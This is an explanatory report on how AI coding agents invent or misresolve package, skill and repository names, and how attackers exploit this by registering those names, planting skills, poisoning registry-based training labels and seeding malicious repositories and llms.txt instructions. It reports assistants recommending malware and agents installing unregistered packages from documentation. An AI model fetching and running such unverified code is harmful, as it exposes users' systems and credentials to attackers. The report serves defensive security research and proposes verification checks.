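Even the best model with a list found the right skill only about one time in six. But the models were already bad at this without the list, and on average they did slightly better with it. Two improved a lot, and the two stronger ones got worse. These results are less negative than Yuan and colleagues' description of the list as crippling the agent's usefulness. The list also didn't work by making the models withhold names, since they gave a name somewhat more often with it than without it.

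A list establishes that a name exists, but the model still has to choose the right entry, which it can't do if the right skill isn't among the ten listed. The study doesn't report how often the right skill was missing, so the low scores could come from the retrieval, the choice or the instruction to stay silent when unsure. The largest of these models has 30 billion parameters, and a frontier model might choose better from the same ten.

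Granite still invented 10% of its package names because the list was only text in its prompt, which a model can fail to follow. Ordinary software can enforce the restriction by comparing each answer with the list and discarding any name that isn't on it. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented package names by monitoring them as the model generates its answer. Either method could bring the rate of invented names to zero, but an agent could still confidently recommend a real package that is the wrong one.

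### Agreement between models

Yuan and colleagues also tried accepting a skill name only if at least two configurations had produced it. This removed 92.8% of the invented names but kept only 44.8% of the real ones. Requiring three configurations removed more than 98% of the invented names and kept 21.9% of the real ones. The rule works because most invented names came from only one configuration. These percentages need some caution because they don't fit the study's other counts. The separate counts of invented names for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338, which is too many if there were 5,669 distinct names and 92.8% of them each came from only one configuration. This test may have used only part of the data.

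Agreement between models is good evidence only when they make mistakes independently, and they often don't. Six models produced the same invented skill name in one of the study's tests. Models from four companies all produced the 104 package names in Churilov's study, so even a unanimous vote would have approved them. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials and forum posts, some of which call a package by an informal name. Models also apply the same naming conventions to packages that don't follow them.

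A model from the same family may be an especially poor backup. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a coding agent on Llama 3.1 8B that passed a request to the larger Llama 3.3 70B when the smaller model's answers kept containing suspect package names. The larger model also failed in 71 of 85 cases. Raj and Sahu recommend a backup from a different family, but they didn't test one. About a third of their prompts were deliberate traps, and another model might have failed on those too.

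Asking one model several times is an even weaker check, because the model can repeat the same invented name. When Yuan and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name in an average of 7.8 runs.

### Projects that share a name

A real name can still lead to the wrong project. Suppose two GitHub accounts each have a repository called harborlight, one for controlling lamps and the other for analysing shipping data. A search may return both, and either result confirms that harborlight exists, but the request "clone harborlight" doesn't indicate which one the user read about.

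This is why, for one project in the cloning experiments, searches still led to a wrong address about half the time. Even with "I need to clone X", the wording that worked best for Gemini 3 Flash, 39% of the model's addresses for that project were wrong. Searching again wouldn't help, because the user has the missing information, or it is on the page where they found the project. The agent could ask for that page, or list the candidates with their owners and descriptions and let the user choose.

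PyPI allows only one project to use each name, so a later project must use a variant, and an agent that uses the obvious name gets whichever project took it first. Tim Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: Checking That the Package Exists Is Not a Defence*, looked up several examples from Raj and Sahu's study. The package haystack searches the memory of running programs and was last released in 2017, while the popular framework for building applications on language models is haystack-ai. Similarly, tabula-py extracts tables from PDF files, while tabula is an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. Both haystack and tabula look like legitimate old projects, and a search would find pages about each of them.

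Different skills on ClawHub can have almost the same slug. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw to install one of the marketplace's most downloaded skills. When running on Opus 4.6, it picked a different skill with nearly the same slug in 2 of 10 trials.

### When a registry lookup misleads

Raj and Sahu's detector flagged 179 package names as invented (counting repetitions), and half of them existed on PyPI. They present this as evidence that a simple lookup misses half of the invented names. But their program collected names from both import lines and install commands, and Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, code that uses the image library Pillow correctly imports PIL, and code that uses tabula-py correctly imports tabula. The name pil alone accounts for 36 of the roughly 90 flags on existing packages, so much of the flagged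 code was probably right. The danger arises when an agent sees the import line and installs a package of that name.

Churilov corrected a related error in an earlier version of that study, which had listed 26 names as inventions of all five models when they were the import names of real packages. JavaScript has similar cases, such as @ember/service, which is a valid import in the Ember framework but has no separate npm package because its code comes inside a larger one. A check that treats every missing name as an invention will produce false blocks, meaning it will refuse to fetch genuine resources that the user wanted.

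On a single computer, Schipper found that a registry search can miss a real program and can match a word that was never meant as a package name. In August 2026, Schipper's agents proposed installing 34 different packages, and the only one missing from the registries was a program that Schipper had written and never published. A faulty script had also picked up three ordinary English words from the agents' text, including "both" and "installation", and all three were registered names. This is a tiny sample, but it illustrates that finding a short name in a registry with millions of entries means little.

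Even confirming that a name is missing takes care, because a lookup can fail when a server is busy. In the latest version of the study, Churilov queried each registry in two ways and repeated both queries at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four queries reported it missing. Timeouts and disagreements counted as unknown. An agent can't wait 12 hours before every installation, but its software can keep "unknown" separate from "absent" and refuse to fetch in either case.

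### Repetition mistaken for confirmation

A name can appear on many pages because they all repeat one mistake. In January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories referred to an npm package called react-codeshift, which didn't exist. Many included instructions for agents to run it with npx, a command that downloads a package and executes it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced all of these references to a single commit (a saved set of changes) from October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills contained the command. The model seems to have combined the names of two real tools for updating code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

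The mistake spread because people copied the skills. About a hundred repositories were forks (copies of a whole project) that kept the file in the same place. One user had put it into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. None of these copies was independent evidence that the package existed. An agent that counted search results would have become more confident as the error spread, but one lookup on npm would have shown that the package did not exist.

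That lookup stopped working on 14 January, when Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name with an empty package to keep attackers from taking it. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is typical of automated mirrors and security scanners, then one to four a day for the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the copied skills. That is plausible, but a person running the same command would add to the download count in the same way.

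Before trusting repeated mentions, an agent or its software can look for signs of copying, such as identical passages, matching file paths or a shared fork history. An error in the original documentation is harder to guard against. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the instructions for MikroORM, a real database library, in July 2025. The instructions included an npx command, but npm reported that the package didn't exist. If a stranger had registered the name first, npx would have asked whether to install the package without showing whose it was.

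## How attackers exploit the names that searches return

A download that fails because the name doesn't exist is a useful warning. An attacker can remove this warning by registering the name. A search can then return a real page, and the name passes an existence check it used to fail.

### From a missing name to a real page

The genuine harborlight is at dkessler/harborlight, but the agent tends to guess harborlight/harborlight. Suppose nobody owns the account harborlight in March. An agent that looks up its guess gets an error, searches for the project and finds dkessler's repository. In April, a stranger registers the account and uploads a copy of dkessler's files. The agent makes the same guess and runs the same checks:

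| Check on harborlight/harborlight | March: no such account | April: stranger's copy in place |
|---|---|---|
| Does the address exist? | No | Yes |
| Can a search return a page at this address? | No | Yes, once the search engine has indexed it |
| Does the README describe the tool the user wants? | Nothing to read | Yes, because it is a copy |
| Does dkessler's own website link to it? | No | No |

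Someone who tested the agent in March would have concluded that the existence check catches the mistake. By April that conclusion is wrong, even though the model and the check haven't changed. The stranger controls what the first three checks examine, but can't edit dkessler's website.

Registering a name also disables any correction that runs only when a lookup fails. Raj and Sahu gave their coding agent a list of 24 import names that differ from the names of the packages to install. One entry replaced pil with Pillow. But the agent consulted the list only if a name was missing from PyPI, and an old package called pil exists, so it never used that entry. Raj and Sahu chose this order to keep a squatter from using the list to get around their second check, a classifier that examines every package that exists. The classifier relies mostly on the number of maintainers and on whether the package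 links to GitHub. A squatter can supply both, and Raj and Sahu acknowledge that the classifier stops only packages whose details look suspicious.

The same problem can affect model training. Churilov describes a training method that reduces invented package names by using the registry to label each name as valid or invented. If an attacker registers the invented names before training, the method labels them as valid and no longer discourages the model from producing them. Researchers call this oracle poisoning.

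Attackers have rarely registered package names invented by models so far, even though part of Churilov's list of these names was accidentally public for about six months. People registered the published and unpublished names at about the same rate, and the data make it unlikely that publication raised the rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. However, at least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries then removed. The attackers behind those packages may have been targeting typing errors rather than model mistakes, but the names would have worked for either purpose.

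### A planted skill

Yuan and colleagues carried out the whole sequence with a harmless skill. They picked a name that Claude Code had repeatedly invented in response to one prompt. They created a public GitHub repository containing a skill file with that name and published a release. When they sent Claude Code the original prompt in a sandbox, it recommended the name again. They gave it access to GitHub and told it to install the skill, and it searched the site, found their placeholder and installed it.

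The search came after the recommendation, so its only use was to confirm or reject a name the agent had already chosen.

In this single case, the researchers chose the name because the agent kept repeating it, and they also gave the instruction to install. The demonstration shows that the sequence can work, but not how often it does.

### How many names an attacker needs

Registering invented names in advance helps an attacker only if models repeat them. Yuan and colleagues ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven configurations and ranked the invented names by how often they recurred. The 25 most frequent names made up 63% of Claude Sonnet's invented recommendations, and the top 50 made up 96%. Across all seven configurations, 500 names made up 57% of the invented recommendations.

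These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers measured coverage on the same prompts that had produced the names. In the main study, Sonnet 4.6 invented almost 3,000 different names. Fifty registrations would cover a much smaller share of those, and an attacker doesn't know exactly what users will ask. The result is more worrying for requests that many people make in similar words.

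Requests for popular repositories fit that description. For five of the ten recent projects that Spira and colleagues tested, the most common answer across six models was an address whose owner name anyone could register. In each case, that address made up 23% to 35% of answers about the project. Finding such names is also cheap. Churilov estimates that a study of the size described above, with almost 200,000 answers from five models, costs about $1,160 in model fees.

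An attacker may also be able to make models invent more package names. In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a skill to include ordinary-looking advice, such as to be imaginative and thorough, that led models to suggest more speculative packages. The skill named no particular package. A version tuned on an open model raised the share of GPT-5's answers containing an invented package from 1.28% to 29.29%. The open model also repeated the same invented names more often, which would let an attacker cover more of its inventions with fewer registrations. A less conspicuous version of the skill had a much weaker effect, raising the open model's rate from 3.53% to 8.26%.

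### Requests for skills on ClawHub

Spira and colleagues also tested requests for skills that did exist. They chose 14 skills on ClawHub and asked OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install each one by its display name. They made each request ten times by hand, always with a fresh assistant and default settings. In 127 of the 140 trials, the assistant resolved the request to a slug that nobody had registered before the study, and in the other 13 it chose the right skill.

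| Type of skill | Skills | Trials | Unregistered slug | Right skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name contains a word the assistant tends to drop | 7 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Display name differs from slug, English documentation | 4 | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Display name differs from slug, Chinese documentation | 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| All | 14 | 140 | 127 | 13 |

To protect other users, the researchers registered the unclaimed slugs themselves and filled them with copies of the genuine skills. They removed the copies at the end of the study.

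The first row of the table covers words such as "skill" and "install". If a skill had the slug skill-harborlight, a model asked to "install skill harborlight" would tend to produce the slug harborlight, as though the word "skill" were part of the command. Spira and colleagues tested four models on one heavily used skill of this kind, and none of the 40 attempts installed the right skill. In 38 attempts, the models produced the same unregistered slug, so an attacker could have caught all 38 by registering it.

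Spira and colleagues blame ClawHub's installation guide, which the assistant reads at every install request and which uses the word "skill" throughout. When they asked six chat models for the install command without showing them the guide, none dropped the word. But some suggested nonexistent packages or download addresses instead, so removing the guide would replace one kind of wrong name with another.

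In the other rows, the display name and the slug have little in common. Suppose a skill is titled Harborlight Fleet Reports and its slug is hl-summary. Even if a user copies the title exactly from the marketplace, the assistant may turn it into the wrong slug, harborlight-fleet-reports. The assistant can't work out the correct slug from the title, so it has to look it up.

Spira and colleagues selected only skills with this kind of name, so the overall rate of 91% doesn't apply to other skills. They didn't estimate how many of the more than 56,000 skills on ClawHub at the time had the same problem. For the skills they selected, the mistake does not seem specific to one assistant. They tried three of them on OpenClaw and two compatible assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, and 85 of 90 trials led to an unregistered slug. They ran all of these tests before OpenClaw switched to install commands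 that include the skill's owner, so the rates may be different now.

### Installing the top result

OpenClaw doesn't always install the first slug it comes up with. When it is unsure, it can search ClawHub and install the top result. It could also show the user the results and ask which skill they want, but Spira and colleagues never saw it do this. For one skill whose display name and slug differed, searching did help OpenClaw recover the right slug in some trials.

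When an assistant always takes the top result, the ranking determines what it installs. ClawHub ranks skills by how well their slugs and descriptions match the words of the query, and a squatter chooses the slug and description of the squatted skill.

The three financial skills with Chinese documentation were missing from the English results because few of their words matched the request, so even English skills that did something else ranked above them. The researchers' copies, which had English slugs, came first in all three searches, scoring 2.3 to 2.9 times as high as the runner-up. Removing a copy would have freed only one of the ten places, so the genuine skill could have ranked tenth at best, and an assistant that installs the top result would still have chosen something else.

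Spira and colleagues recommend that developers make agents search before every fetch. This would correct many wrong guesses about who owns a repository, but it would have made no difference in one case from their ClawHub tests. The assistant would have searched, found a copied skill whose name matched the request exactly, and installed it.

In its reply to the researchers, ClawHub agreed that wrong identifiers are a supply-chain risk, but argued that registering a slug isn't enough for an attack because automated reviews and scans block malicious releases. The study doesn't test this argument, since the published copies were harmless and Spira and colleagues ran their malicious skill only on their own machine. They cite other research that found ways around such scanners and a report of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. ClawHub told them it was considering changes, including reserving high-risk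 names, checking new slugs for similarity to existing ones, and making assistants look up a skill's details before they install it.

### Malicious skills and copied repositories

Criminals were publishing malware on ClawHub before these experiments came out. In February, VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, described a ClawHub user whose skills looked legitimate but consistently delivered malware. It had analysed 314 skills from this account, and the number was still growing. A publisher with hundreds of plausible skills doesn't have to predict what a model will invent, because some are likely to match what people ask for.

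A much larger campaign, FakeGit, takes the same approach on GitHub. The most detailed account is *AgentBaiting* (2026) by Island, which sells a secure browser to businesses. Island counted about 7,600 malicious repositories under about 6,600 accounts. About 1,400 of the repositories concerned AI tools or workflows, and more than 800 of those posed as skills or MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to a service such as a database or an email account. The attackers created nearly 300 AI-related repositories in April 2026, the most in any month.

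The repositories copy real projects or describe invented ones, and some appear under profiles that imitate real developers. The README contains instructions to download and run a file that installs SmartLoader, which then installs software that steals passwords and active login sessions. One fake repository imitated a popular collection of skills that had more than 67,000 stars. The fake had 63, which might be enough to reassure someone who didn't compare the two.

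Island also found more than 600 listings for the campaign's fake skills and servers in public catalogues of agent tools. It couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the catalogues had collected them automatically. Some of the catalogue pages reproduced the repository's README, including the link to the malware. An agent could therefore find the same tool on GitHub and in two catalogues and count three sources, even though the attacker wrote the text on all three pages. Island advises companies not to treat a catalogue listing as evidence that a tool is legitimate.

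The public download counters of about 200 of the campaign's repositories add up to more than 14 million downloads, an average of roughly 70,000 each. This total doesn't measure the number of victims, because the counters can include automated and repeated downloads, and people may download a file without running it. Thousands of the other repositories stored the malware among their ordinary files, for which GitHub doesn't publish a download count, so the total number of downloads is unknown.

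### Assistants that recommended malware

Island tested whether AI assistants would find the campaign's repositories without being given a link. It asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and to give installation instructions. Claude Code searched the web and opened two repositories, one genuine and one malicious. It recommended the genuine one but offered the malicious one as an alternative, repeating the attacker's instructions to run a program and click past any security warning. In other runs, it examined the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

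Gemini and ChatGPT did worse when asked for a free MCP server for Walmart. Gemini's first recommendation was a malicious repository, which it described as free and open source. The repository offered a counterfeit installer that criminals had put online for real victims to find. ChatGPT listed the same repository among three options and called it the best place to start.

In these tests, the user asked for a kind of tool, and the attackers had published a repository that fitted the description. The assistants didn't necessarily make up a name, and a check for invented names would have found nothing wrong because the repository existed under exactly the name the assistant gave. The users also asked for something free without naming a developer, so the assistants had no official source to compare with the results.

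Island doesn't say how many times it ran each request or how often the assistants chose a malicious repository, so readers can't calculate a rate from its examples. The examples also don't show an automatic infection. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an agent can end up doing what the attacker wants "without any intervention from a human user," but in Island's published examples, the assistants found and recommended the malware and left the user to download and run it. In the planted-skill test, Claude Code did install the skill itself, but the skill was harmless and the researchers had told it to go ahead.

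Most FakeGit victims so far have probably been people who found the repositories themselves. The campaign targeted developers for years before it turned to agent tools, more than 80% of its repositories have no connection to AI, and its instructions are written for someone who can download a file and open it. Island doesn't describe any real infection that began with an agent's search. But the attackers would need to change very little to reach agents, because an agent with a shell can follow the same instructions.

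These fakes differ from genuine tools in a way that is easy to check. Island notes that a genuine skill or MCP server normally consists of source code and a file describing it, while the campaign's downloads were Windows programs packaged with a disguised data file. Island recommends rejecting any agent tool that installs through a downloaded program. This rule would have stopped the fakes in Island's examples regardless of their names or search rankings. It could also block some genuine tools that developers distribute as programs, and it would not stop a skill that consists only of harmful written instructions.

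### Invented web addresses

Attackers can register invented web domains, just as they can register invented package names. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research group. The group asked models about numerous brands and collected millions of links from their answers. Many of the linked domains had no owner, and different models often invented the same ones. Unit 42 found that attackers had registered two invented domains, one resembling a national postal service's and the other a bank's.

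These attacks targeted people, who might enter a password on the fake site. Criminals registered lookalike addresses for banks and postal services long before language models existed, so a fake address that matches one a model invented doesn't prove that the attackers got the idea from a model. Either way, new domains are hard for security filters to classify because they have no history of abuse.

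An agent that invents a domain can undermine its own check for a wrong repository. Suppose the agent guesses the name harborlight/harborlight and tries to confirm it by visiting the developer's website, but guesses that address too. If the same stranger has registered both, the website and the repository will link to each other. The agent will then have found two sources that agree, even though neither comes from dkessler.

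## Checking the link to the official developer

An agent that started from dkessler's real website would find a link to dkessler/harborlight but not to the stranger's copy. To check that a download is linked to the official developer, an agent therefore has to find the developer before it looks for the download.

### The two-way check

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the developer's own website or account by some route other than the search that produced the download address. For harborlight, this could be the article in which the user read about the tool.
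2. Follow the link from that website to the resource, and use the address in the link instead of the one the agent guessed.
3. Open the resource and see whether it links back to the website.
4. Confirm that the developer controls the address at the end of the link.

A link from dkessler's website to the resource is much stronger evidence than a link from the resource to the website. Only someone who can edit the website can add a link there, but anyone can put dkessler's web address in their own repository. A squatter who copies the whole project also copies that address, because it is already in the README.

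Checking whether the repository links back to the official website still helps catch honest mistakes. The website may link to an old address that now holds an unrelated project, whose files will probably mention a different site or none. But many genuine repositories don't link to a website, so a missing link is a reason to ask the user, not proof of fraud.

The software that makes the comparison has to match the complete address. A program that only looks for some link to GitHub, or for the word "harborlight" in a link, would accept the wrong owner. The link should count only if it appears on a page that the developer writes, because many companies host forums, comment sections or galleries of community projects on their official domains, and outsiders can post links there.

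Two projects called harborlight can each have a genuine website that links to a genuine repository, so passing the check doesn't show which project the user meant.

Some projects have no website, and their only official presence is a GitHub account. The agent then has to confirm from an outside source that the account belongs to the developer. If it can't, it should show the user the candidate repositories rather than treat the most polished one as official.

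### Choosing a starting point

The check becomes circular if the agent finds the official website the same way it found the download. Suppose it searches for harborlight, opens the first repository, then searches for "harborlight official website" to confirm that the repository is official. If someone has put up a fake repository and a fake website under that name, both searches can return fakes, and the agent can carry out steps 2 and 3 correctly without noticing. Clicking the website link in the repository's README is worse, since the repository's owner chose where it leads.

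Anyone auditing such a check can ask whether the person who published the resource could also have written the page that confirms it. If so, the page isn't a trust anchor. Possible starting points differ a lot in what a stranger would need to fake them:

| Starting point | What a stranger would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A list of approved addresses kept by the user's organization | Permission to edit the list | Covers only projects that someone has already checked |
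| A website the user already logs in to or pays for | Control of the site or its domain | Its instructions may contain wrong names |
| A registry namespace tied to a web domain | Control of that domain | The domain may be a lookalike |
| A registry namespace given to whoever registers first | A free account, if the name is available | Doesn't show that the holder is the company of that name |
| A search result | A page that matches the query | Doesn't show who wrote the page |

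A stored list and a familiar website are reliable references because they existed before the request. A squatter can work out which address a model tends to guess and register it, but can't add it to a list on someone else's computer. However, a person has to check each project once, and someone has to update the list when a project moves.

The article where the user read about a tool is a moderately reliable source for the link to its developer. A link in an established magazine is reasonable evidence, but the attacker could have written an anonymous forum post that contains the link.

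An agent could check against the model's own memory, which doesn't depend on current search results. That memory may be as reliable for the websites of famous companies as it was for the owners of famous old repositories. But it failed on recent projects, and an agent can't easily tell whether the answer it has just produced is reliable.

### What a registry's namespace proves

A namespace is the part of an identifier that groups one publisher's resources, such as the scope @clerk on npm. A user can trust that all packages under @clerk come from the same publisher, but the scope doesn't prove that this publisher is the company Clerk.

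Attackers have started to use this gap. SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting* describes a technique, discovered in June 2026, in which someone registers an unclaimed scope that resembles a vendor's web domain or brand. The vendor's real scope may be different, and npm gives each scope to the first person who requests it, without checking trademarks. An agent that guesses a scope from a company's web address could therefore download a stranger's package, so it has to get the scope from the company's own documentation.

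The official registry for MCP servers has stricter rules for publishers. When it opened in September 2025, publishers had to prove control of a web domain to use a name based on it, and log in to a GitHub account to use a name based on that account. If the server came as a package, the package had to contain the server's registry name. The registry could thus check that the listing and the package identified each other. Someone with a lookalike domain could still pass, so the user would need to know the right domain.

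PyPI separates the details it has verified on a package's page from those the uploader entered. It can verify a link to a repository if that repository's automated release process published the package, which shows that the same people control the package and the repository. A squatter could also get a verified link by copying the developer's repository and publishing a package from the copy. The verified link is useful once the agent has established that the repository is the developer's.

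Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, puts an account name in front of each model's name, as GitHub does with repositories. A well-known company's name in a model's title is no evidence of who uploaded it. The company's own website should link to the account if it is official.

### Official instructions with unclaimed names

Even a developer's official website can give the wrong name for a resource. In August 2026, researchers reported a large search for such errors in llms.txt files, which are website guides for AI agents. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024. Each file lists a site's important pages with a short note on each, and software companies often include installation steps.

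The llms.txt format has spread quickly. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files, two thirds of them produced by a plugin. Visitors have little reason to open these files, so mistakes can go unnoticed. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found llms.txt files at 110 of 736 hosting and infrastructure companies and reported that the format's specification has no security model.

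*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes an Ars Technica report on a scan by Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup. They scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies, and found 8,265 files. Of these, 120 pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Each of the 120 files was on a different domain, so the problem affected about 2% of the domains scanned.

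Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives slightly different figures, with 8,565 files and 237 bad references. The file counts differ in only one digit, which suggests a typing error in one of them, and the share of affected files is about 1.4% or 1.5% with either count. The 237 references are consistent with the 120 affected files if a typical affected file had about two bad references.

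The unclaimed package names were in six registries, including PyPI and npm. The domains included expired registrations and abandoned addresses at hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify, where a new customer can take over a name that a previous customer gave up. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes that include renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and text invented by a language model. So some of these names were probably correct when the company wrote them down.

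Hertz and colleagues then registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted the team's server when run. The first contact arrived within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company's environment, and a second Fortune 500 company followed within the hour (三村, 2026, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*). A few dozen more contacts came later, some from startups.

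Contacts like these can come from security scanners, which routinely run new packages to see what they do. But the researchers' packages also recorded which programs had started each installation. Those records are better evidence than a download counter, and they showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

The researchers also tested five configurations of leading models and two command-line agents. 三村 reports that in some cases an agent given only the vendor's name looked up the official documentation by itself and installed the unregistered package. Hertz says this happens because agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them".

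We can't calculate a rate from a few dozen contacts, because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing. But the contacts show that the danger is real even inside large companies, where security teams might have been expected to prevent it. These agents had found the official site, so a rule requiring a search before fetching would have led them to the same instruction.

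### The Clerk case

A stranger had already registered one of the names, clerk-next-fix-auth-protection, on npm. It is the name of a command in @clerk/eslint-plugin, an npm package from Clerk, a company that provides login systems for websites. The command adds missing login checks to a project's code. Clerk's documentation for agents referred to the command in a way that could lead an agent to look for an npm package of the same name, which Clerk had never registered.

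The confusion is possible because npx first looks for a command on the user's computer. If it doesn't find it there, it treats the command's name as a package name and downloads that package from npm. Someone who hadn't installed Clerk's plugin would therefore have run the stranger's program. A developer testing the instruction on a machine with the plugin installed would have run Clerk's program and seen nothing wrong.

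The public database OSV, which records vulnerable and malicious packages, has listed the stranger's package since 24 July 2026. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), the package contained no working code. During installation, it sent the user's name, the computer's name, the current folder and the time to an outside server.

That is mild compared with the password-stealing software in other campaigns. The entry describes it as a reconnaissance probe. The publisher could have been a criminal looking for victims or someone testing the weakness without telling Clerk. A later version could have done much more with the same access.

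The entry also calls the package a typosquat, meaning a name that relies on a spelling mistake, but a user could have reached it by copying Clerk's command exactly.

The two-way check would also have failed here if it had stopped at step 3. Clerk's website was a sound starting point, since customers already had accounts there, and the package name came from Clerk's documentation. The stranger could have made the package link back to Clerk by entering Clerk's web address in the package's details. Only checking who controlled the package would have exposed the problem.

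Clerk corrected its documentation after the researchers reported the case. The command now names the package it belongs to, which Clerk says ensures that it always runs from Clerk's own package.

### The same mistake in other documentation

Official documents contained unclaimed names before llms.txt became common. The harmless package that Bar Lanyado published under an invented name was huggingface-cli, while the genuine tool was part of huggingface_hub. Aikido reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the invented install command into the README of one of its public repositories. Anyone who traced the command to that README would have found that the repository did belong to Alibaba.

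Eriksen found the problem in MikroORM's documentation, then looked for it across npm. Eriksen extracted npx commands from every package's README and settings, compared them with the registry, and found many names that nobody owned. Aikido registered 14 of them in July 2025 and had 128 by the end of January 2026. Together they received 121,539 downloads over the seven months.

Three names accounted for 79% of the downloads. The most popular was openapi-generator-cli, with 48,356. The genuine package is @openapitools/openapi-generator-cli, so users were mistakenly leaving out the scope. npm's filter against confusingly similar names had rejected some of Eriksen's other registrations but allowed this one.

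Most of the 128 names attracted little real use. Eriksen gives separate figures for 14 of them, and the others average about 117 downloads each. Scanners and mirrors produce 60 to 100 downloads each time someone publishes a version. An attacker would gain most from a few popular tools, which are also the easiest for their developers to protect.

npm has known about the weakness for some time. A researcher reported in August 2024 that a stranger could register a command's name and have npx run the wrong package. SafeDep notes that npm rejected the report, describing the behaviour as "consistent with documented expectations." Agents and their users can't assume that the registry will close the gap.

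### Confirming control of the destination

The developer's official repository is a good place to start when checking a package. In an npm project, the package.json file gives the package's name and lists the commands it provides. If the agent finds clerk-next-fix-auth-protection among those commands, it should install the package that contains the command, not a package with the command's name.

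The agent's software can then look up who publishes the package on the registry. It is a good sign if the package is in a scope that the developer's documentation uses consistently. A package outside that scope needs more evidence, such as a publishing account shared with the developer's other packages or a signed build record that links it to the official repository. Refusing every package without a scope would be simple, but it would block many genuine packages.

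Some installation instructions tell the user to download a script from a website and run it immediately. If the script is on the developer's main domain, whoever controls the official site probably controls the script as well. If it is on a free address at a hosting service, the address doesn't show whether the developer still controls it. The fetch gate should treat a script on any other domain as a new resource with its own checks, even when an official page links to it.

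A lookup in a database of known malware takes little effort to add. In the Clerk case, it could have stopped the package from 24 July onward, about five weeks before the research made the news. It wouldn't have helped anyone who installed the package before the database entry appeared.

Developers can remove much of the risk by running their published instructions on a clean computer, where a missing package causes an error. Eriksen also advises them to register the obvious variants of their tools' names. Users can set an option that restricts npx to programs already on the computer. An agent that always uses this option will get an error instead of possibly downloading a stranger's package, and it can then look up which package the command belongs to.

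A successful check can become outdated, because a domain can expire and a stranger can sometimes take the name of a deleted account. An organization that stores approved addresses should therefore record when it checked each one and recheck them periodically, starting with addresses on domains the developer doesn't own.

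## Checking the owner and the history

Many projects have no official website, and an agent can't always find the ones that exist. Its software can still check the owner's account and the project's history, which GitHub and the package registries publish through an API, an interface that programs can query. These checks catch careless fakes, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a resource is genuine than an official website would be. Most of the details are easy to forge, and many genuine projects are too new to have much of a record.

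| Signal | What it is evidence of | How a program reads it | What forging it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | How long the account has existed | Creation date from the API | Waiting, or buying an old account |
| Owner's other work | The account has published before | List of the account's repositories | Copying other people's projects |
| Repository age | How long the repository has been on GitHub | Creation date from the API | Waiting, or reusing an old repository |
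| Commits | Someone has worked on the files over time | Commit list with names and dates | Nothing, since the committer chooses both |
| Contributors | Several people have taken part | List that GitHub compiles from the commits | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Stars | Other accounts have shown interest | Star count and list of accounts | From about $0.10 per star |
| Downloads | People or programs have fetched the files | Registry statistics | Writing a short script |
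| Change of owner or name | Whether the resource is still the one someone approved | Comparison of stored and current ID numbers | Stealing the account, which keeps its number |

### Age and other work

GitHub sets the creation dates of accounts and repositories itself, so an owner can't backdate them. To tell how old a repository is, a program has to read its creation date rather than the dates of its commits. If a stranger uploads a copy of dkessler's harborlight in April, the copy can include all of dkessler's earlier commits and appear years old, but its creation date will still be in April.

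An attacker can get around a minimum-age rule by waiting or by buying an older account. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that criminals sell GitHub accounts on the dark web. He and colleagues also found a repository that looked like a machine-learning project until its owner added a link to malware six months after creating it. By then, it would have passed most minimum-age rules.

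An owner's other repositories are weak evidence unless outsiders have clearly used them. The attackers behind FakeGit invented whole developer profiles, and anyone can fill an account with other people's code. GitHub labels a copy as a fork if the owner used the site's fork feature, but not if they downloaded the files and uploaded them again.

### Commits under someone else's name

Git doesn't check who made a commit. It records whatever name, email address and date the committer's computer supplies. GitHub then matches the email address to an account and displays that account beside the commit, so a repository can appear to be the work of someone who has never seen it.

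The Python developer Roman Imankulov came across such a repository in June 2026, when a supposed recruiter asked for help with a broken project (Imankulov, *A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer*, 2026). All 39 commits carried the name and email address of a real engineer with a personal website and a long history on GitHub. When Imankulov got in touch, the engineer denied any involvement. The news report *Python dev saved from disaster by intuition... and AI* (Claburn, 2026) adds that impostors had used the engineer's identity on GitHub more than once.

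Installing the project would have started a hidden program that ran whatever the attacker's server sent. The repository would have passed a check for an experienced author. Imankulov skimmed the file containing the backdoor and saw only sloppy code. Imankulov then had a coding agent read the files on a disposable server, without permission to run anything, and the agent found the backdoor almost immediately.

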